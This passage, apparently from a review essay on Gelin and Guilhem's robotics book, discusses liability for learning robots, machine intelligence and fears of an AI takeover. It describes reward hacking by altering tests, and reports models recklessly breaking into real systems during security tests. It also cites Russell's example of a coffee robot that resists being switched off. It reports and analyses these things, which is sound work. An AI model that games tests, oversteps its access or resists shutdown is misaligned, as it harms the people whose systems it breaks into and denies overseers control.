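Engineers at the carmaker wrote or trained the update in the example, so its human origin is clear. Learning makes the origin harder to trace, since a robot may pick up a habit that nobody chose. The draft European resolution of 2016 proposed to divide responsibility according to the instructions people had given the robot, its autonomy and the length of its "education". Nevejans feared that judges would struggle to apply this. She preferred to start from the source of the problem, with the designer answering for a bad algorithm and the owner or user for bad training. But she recognised that if several shops rent the same robot in turn, nobody may be able to tell which one taught it the harmful behaviour. In that case, she would hold the rental company responsible unless it could prove otherwise.

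At Le Déaut and Sido's hearing, the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron pointed out that robots of the same model would share what they learned through a remote server, so any of them would make the same mistake in the same situation. Blaming one robot, or one owner, for something the whole fleet had learned would make little sense. The company that runs the server is in a much better position to notice and correct the mistake.

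The new directive follows similar reasoning. A court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to learn after the sale, as the deputy Houlié told the French government in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*. The manufacturer also remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. In one of Kowalski's examples, which closely resembles the accident described here, a self-driving car crashes because of a faulty remote update. The carmaker can be liable even though the defect appeared after the sale.

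This is a better answer than human origin, because a court can usually find out who was able to update the car, even when nobody can reconstruct how it learned to ignore dark clothing. But a manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and carmakers will probably try this for learned behaviour. The defence would be harder to use once near misses had been reported. In November 2023, France's highest civil court confirmed that victims can also sue a producer for fault, for instance for leaving a product in circulation despite knowing of a defect (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026).

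The directive mainly concerns manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so users who train or deploy a system badly are a separate problem. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including those against users. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, 2026). Fault-based claims remain under national law.

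The product directive also excludes purely financial losses. A company that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their savings. The exclusion matters little to a pedestrian hurt by a car, but it matters to anyone who lets an agent handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by its agent.

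## Machine intelligence and the fear of a takeover

Many people fear a takeover in which machines escape human control and come to dominate people. Dolbeau-Bandin reports no passage in which Gelin and Guilhem address that scenario directly. But their second chapter, on robot intelligence, gives some reasons not to worry about it yet.

Gelin and Guilhem use the example of a chess-playing machine. In Dolbeau-Bandin's paraphrase, the machine wins within the rules, and its intelligence draws on what already exists and reproduces it. Robots learn specific tasks by imitation and association. For now, they depend on people and on a very explicit environment, presumably one where someone has decided in advance what can happen and what counts as success. A factory comes close to this because engineers lay it out for production, while a home is much messier.

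### Chess, Go and new mathematics

Chess is a rather poor example of imitation, because a traditional chess program calculates its moves rather than copying anybody's game. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores each resulting position using rules that people wrote, and chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. Suppose it can capture a knight, worth three points, but the opponent can then take its queen, worth nine, leaving it six points down. If it can instead move a bishop and keep the score level whatever the opponent does, it moves the bishop.

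AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, five months before the book came out, relied more on imitation. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's own model put the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in 10,000. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone. So the claim was already doubtful when Gelin and Guilhem made it, and it was out of date for board games a year later.

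Versions of it are still popular in France. At a July 2025 meeting transcribed in the Académie des technologies' *Robotique* (2025), the roboticist Raja Chatila said that AI rests on statistical imitation instead of causal reasoning. He had asked OpenAI's o3 model to plan how a robot would stack six cubes, which it did correctly. He had then asked it to put "the cup" on the blue cube, although nobody had mentioned a cup, and the model added two steps to the plan. Chatila thought that a system capable of reasoning would have asked which cup. He may be right, but many people would also have assumed that there was a cup.

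Language models calculate the most probable sequence of words from past text. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), the philosopher Anne Alombert argues that they therefore eliminate whatever is original and produce nothing new.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The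 model constructed spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere only if one allows creases. Nobody had known whether such spaces existed, so the model had no example to copy.

The book's claim still has some merit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, but OpenAI denies this. AI-assisted searches have broken records for rank, a property of elliptic curves, but with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

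But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so "draws on what exists" describes them too. If the phrase means that a machine can't find anything people didn't already know, it is false.

The point about an explicit environment has aged much better. Mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules, and a computer can check a finished proof step by step. An AI system can therefore try an enormous number of ideas and find out which ones work, but much of life can't be checked this way.

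### Lovers, enemies and moderates

The lovers of technology in Gelin and Guilhem's fourth chapter include the extropians, who hope technology will make people immortal; the technoprogressives, who want laws to ensure that everyone shares in progress; and the singularitarians, who expect robots to repair and improve themselves. The opponents include the neo-Luddites, who see technical advances as a danger to people and their environment, and the bioconservatives, who want to protect living things in general.

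The chapter surveys these groups because they "could influence the acceptability of robots" (p. 89). That is a reasonable concern for a company that sells robots, but it turns a prediction about machines into a question of public attitudes. Whether a machine can improve itself is a factual question, and someone who believes it can may be delighted or horrified.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation founded in 2014, shows why the distinction matters. Dolbeau-Bandin lists it as a moderate group that asks thoughtful questions about the economic, legal and ethical effects of AI. But it had already gone beyond asking questions in July 2015, when it published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose their targets without meaningful human control. In March 2023, it called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's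 best model, for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. In October 2025, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it.

The institute no longer fits easily into the book's categories. It wants to stop the technology the singularitarians look forward to because it takes their prediction seriously. But it doesn't oppose technology in general, so it isn't neo-Luddite either.

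### Programming and training

Gelin answered fears about intelligent machines more directly in August 2016, when Byron Reese interviewed him in *Gigaom Talks with Rodolphe Gelin about Robotics*. Reese asked whether robots would become conscious once they had enough computing power. Gelin didn't think a chess machine would, however powerful it was. A robot, he said, "does what it has been programmed to do", so it could be conscious only if a person had somehow programmed consciousness into it. If something like consciousness appeared by accident, it would be a glitch that the designer should detect and correct. Gelin thought a developer who wanted a conscious robot could probably build one, but he doubted that people wanted a machine judging the morality of what they do.

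This describes traditional programming well. In his lecture slides *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux*, the computer scientist François Fleuret (2024) gives the example of a few lines of code that break 15,345 into its prime factors. The program tries dividing by 2, then by 3, and so on. Each time a division leaves no remainder, it prints the divisor and continues with the quotient. The result is 3, 3, 5, 11 and 31. The programmer has spelled out every step, so anyone who can read the code can see why it gives that answer.

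Fleuret says modern AI "programs itself". A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. A training program gives the model some text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the numbers very slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later the model attempts whole tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score. Engineers write the training program and choose the texts, tasks and scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour.

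The difference matters when the scoring doesn't quite match what the engineers want. If they reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, for example, it can earn the reward by writing good code or by altering the tests so that any code passes. Training strengthens both habits unless somebody notices, so the model may cheat even though nobody programmed it to.

The computer still executes its instructions exactly, as Gelin could reply, but that is no longer reassuring. His remark was reassuring because it suggested that the designer knows what is in the machine and can correct it. Fleuret calls these systems hard to analyse and interpret. ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute, warned in a 2023 position paper that they remain opaque and impossible to control without a scientific understanding of them. It also dismissed prophecies of human extinction as an extreme reaction, so a person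 can accept the problem of control without expecting extinction.

The book itself sits awkwardly with Gelin's remark, since its definition of a robot includes the ability to learn, as Nao did with cup-and-ball.

Gelin may well be right that computing power alone won't produce consciousness. But his phrase "a question of design" leaves open whether the designer has to intend the result. Models already gain abilities through training that nobody programmed individually. Nobody knows whether consciousness could arise that way, and a machine would not need to be conscious to escape control.

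Gelin seems to have said little in public about language models since. His short illustrated book *Dernières nouvelles de l'IA* (2022), which explains self-driving cars, face recognition and machine translation, came out seven months before ChatGPT. In Renault Group's *Artificial intelligence, here to help?*, an undated article published after ChatGPT's release, he calls AI "not a revolution but an evolution". That is a fair description of the carmaker's driver-assistance cameras and industrial processes, which he was discussing. The article also says, in the company's words rather than Gelin's, that AI is not about machines with free will that might annihilate us.

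### No hostile will

Gelin and Guilhem came closer to the subject of a takeover in their next joint book, *L'intelligence artificielle, avec ou contre nous ?*, which went on sale on 9 December 2020, although some listings give 2021. The book has two halves, a "white book" for AI and a "black book" against it. Even in the black book, they begin one chapter by conceding that AI will probably never have a will of its own that is hostile to humans (p. 223).

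Gelin and Guilhem think the real danger is that AI already limits people's freedom to think and act, with the users' own help. A social network learns from a person's visits, friends and likes what pleases them, and shows them more of it, so a hunter, for example, will never come across a group that campaigns for rabbits. Each group then hears mostly from itself and drifts towards more extreme views. Companies can also have AI use this knowledge to pick whom to target, then shape the message with nudges, which exploit people's mental biases to change their behaviour without forcing them. Gelin and Guilhem expected such campaigns to become cheaper and to cross language barriers more easily, and they warned about faked videos and voices. Fraudsters had already used a cloned voice in 2019 to get about €220,000 out of a British company.

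Gelin and Guilhem were right about falling costs and language barriers, since anyone can now generate fluent text in dozens of languages. They were too confident about the effects. They write that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica influenced many people's votes and was active in the Brexit referendum through a Canadian firm. Two months before their book appeared, the British data protection regulator reported finding no significant involvement by the company in the referendum campaign. The evidence on filter bubbles is also weaker than the chapter suggests. During the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut by about a third the like-minded content that thousands of Facebook users saw, and found no measurable change in how polarised they were.

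Chatbots may be a bigger concern. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with chatbots shifted the political opinions of British adults by several percentage points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Gelin and Guilhem therefore seem to have been right to worry about persuasion by machines, but wrong about how much targeting would add to it.

What about the concession itself? The best recent test comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had brushed aside evidence that their surroundings were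 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. (The assessment does not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported, in which Anthropic later found serious dishonesty.)

Nothing in the four cases suggests hostile intent. The models continued their tasks past the point where a careful person would have stopped. The cases therefore don't contradict Gelin and Guilhem's claim about a hostile will, but that claim is much less comforting than it sounds, because breaking into a company's systems harms the company whatever the intruder's motive.

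The computer scientist Gérard Berry made a similar point more rudely. According to the broadcast transcript *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?*, published by the association April, he said that computers are dangerous because they are completely stupid, not because they are conscious. His explanation fits the recklessness, but a stupid program could not have broken into the systems, so the danger came from great skill combined with poor judgement.

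Most researchers who take a takeover seriously don't assume that machines would be hostile either. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. It doesn't need to hate anyone or care about its own survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and a more capable machine would have more ways to keep people from switching it off.

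Breaking into a few systems during a test is still very far from dominating humanity. To take over, a system would have to plan over a long period, gather resources and withstand people's attempts to stop it, and the four incidents show none of that. They also began with a human mistake that testers can avoid repeating. They do show that a model can misjudge its situation and cause real damage that nobody intended.

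### Robots lag behind software

In July 2025, Chatila told the Académie des technologies that no robot could yet make coffee on a machine it didn't already know, so Russell's coffee robot would have trouble with its task. Simulated training videos often leave out weight and inertia, and many demonstrations had failed because the robot nudged the object it was trying to pick up.

Results from 2026 suggest that the problem is far from solved. Le Fil Robotique's *Le jeu de l'imitateur* (2026) describes a test of whether robots can grasp the purpose of a human demonstration instead of just repeating the movement. Over four levels, the robot's surroundings became less and less like those in the demonstration. The nine AI models tested held up through the first three levels, but none succeeded more than 13% of the time at the hardest.

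Even simple perception can fail outside a simulation. In Le Fil Robotique's *Entretien avec José António Bernardo, chef de projet R&D chez ABMI Groupe* (2026), an engineer at the ABMI group recalls that his team's vision system for a robotic arm found 99.4% of its targets in simulation but only 27% on the real machine. Narrowing the gap to eight points took several months. The arm's own software also returned the status "OK" when the arm was 24 millimetres off target.

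Manufacturers are still developing robots despite fears of a takeover. The Chinese carmaker XPENG plans to deliver its first humanoid robots in the first half of 2027, initially to shops and shopping centres, according to Le Fil Robotique's *XPENG prévoit de livrer des robots humanoïdes en 2027* (2026). About industry, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Genesis AI* (2026) reports that 95% of tasks are still manual, though the figure appears in a profile of a start-up that hopes to automate them.

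Gelin and Guilhem's remark about explicit environments still holds for robots ten years later, and an army of humanoids is not a realistic threat in 2026. But software doesn't need a body to break into a computer, move money or persuade a person to do something for it, so the clumsiness of robots is no reason to feel safe.

### The robot as a human double

Some French philosophers think the fear of a takeover is confused. Alombert takes the argument from Gilbert Simondon, who criticised a "mythical representation of the robot" in 1958. People imagine the machine as a double of themselves, with a soul and a life of its own, and forget that they design it, build it and use it. Laumond, the roboticist who mocked the idea of robots with empathy, also wanted to "demythologise" the robot in 2016.

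Alombert also takes a political point from the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. In a 1980 lecture, he complained that expressions such as "artificial brain" had begun as useful scientific models but had become advertising, which hid the people making decisions behind an anonymous machine. Alombert sees the same myth in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which warned about "digital minds". For Alombert, the danger of AI comes from a few private companies that automate writing and thinking, make culture more uniform and flood the internet with falsehoods. Talk of a machine uprising, Alombert argues, distracts people from asking who owns the machines and what they are for. Gelin and Guilhem take a similar view in their black book.

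The argument works well against the Golem and films about robot rebellions, and to some extent against Aldebaran, which gave its machines a face and a friendly voice. But a fear isn't mistaken just because it resembles an old myth. Stories can describe things that later become possible, as stories about flying did long before there were aeroplanes.

The serious version of the fear doesn't depend on the machine being a double with a soul, either. The 2023 letter complains of digital minds that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and the complaint would be just as strong if it said "programs" instead of "minds". Simondon's reminder that people design their machines also answers the fear less well than it did in 1958, because engineers now design the training and have to find out afterwards what it has produced.

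Canguilhem's warning is harder to dismiss. People should answer for the incidents of 2026, which are easily described as machines breaking out on their own. They had set up the tests, connected them to the internet by mistake and decided to build models with those skills. But a company can be fully responsible for a machine and still fail to control it, and blaming the company afterwards does not bring the machine back under control.
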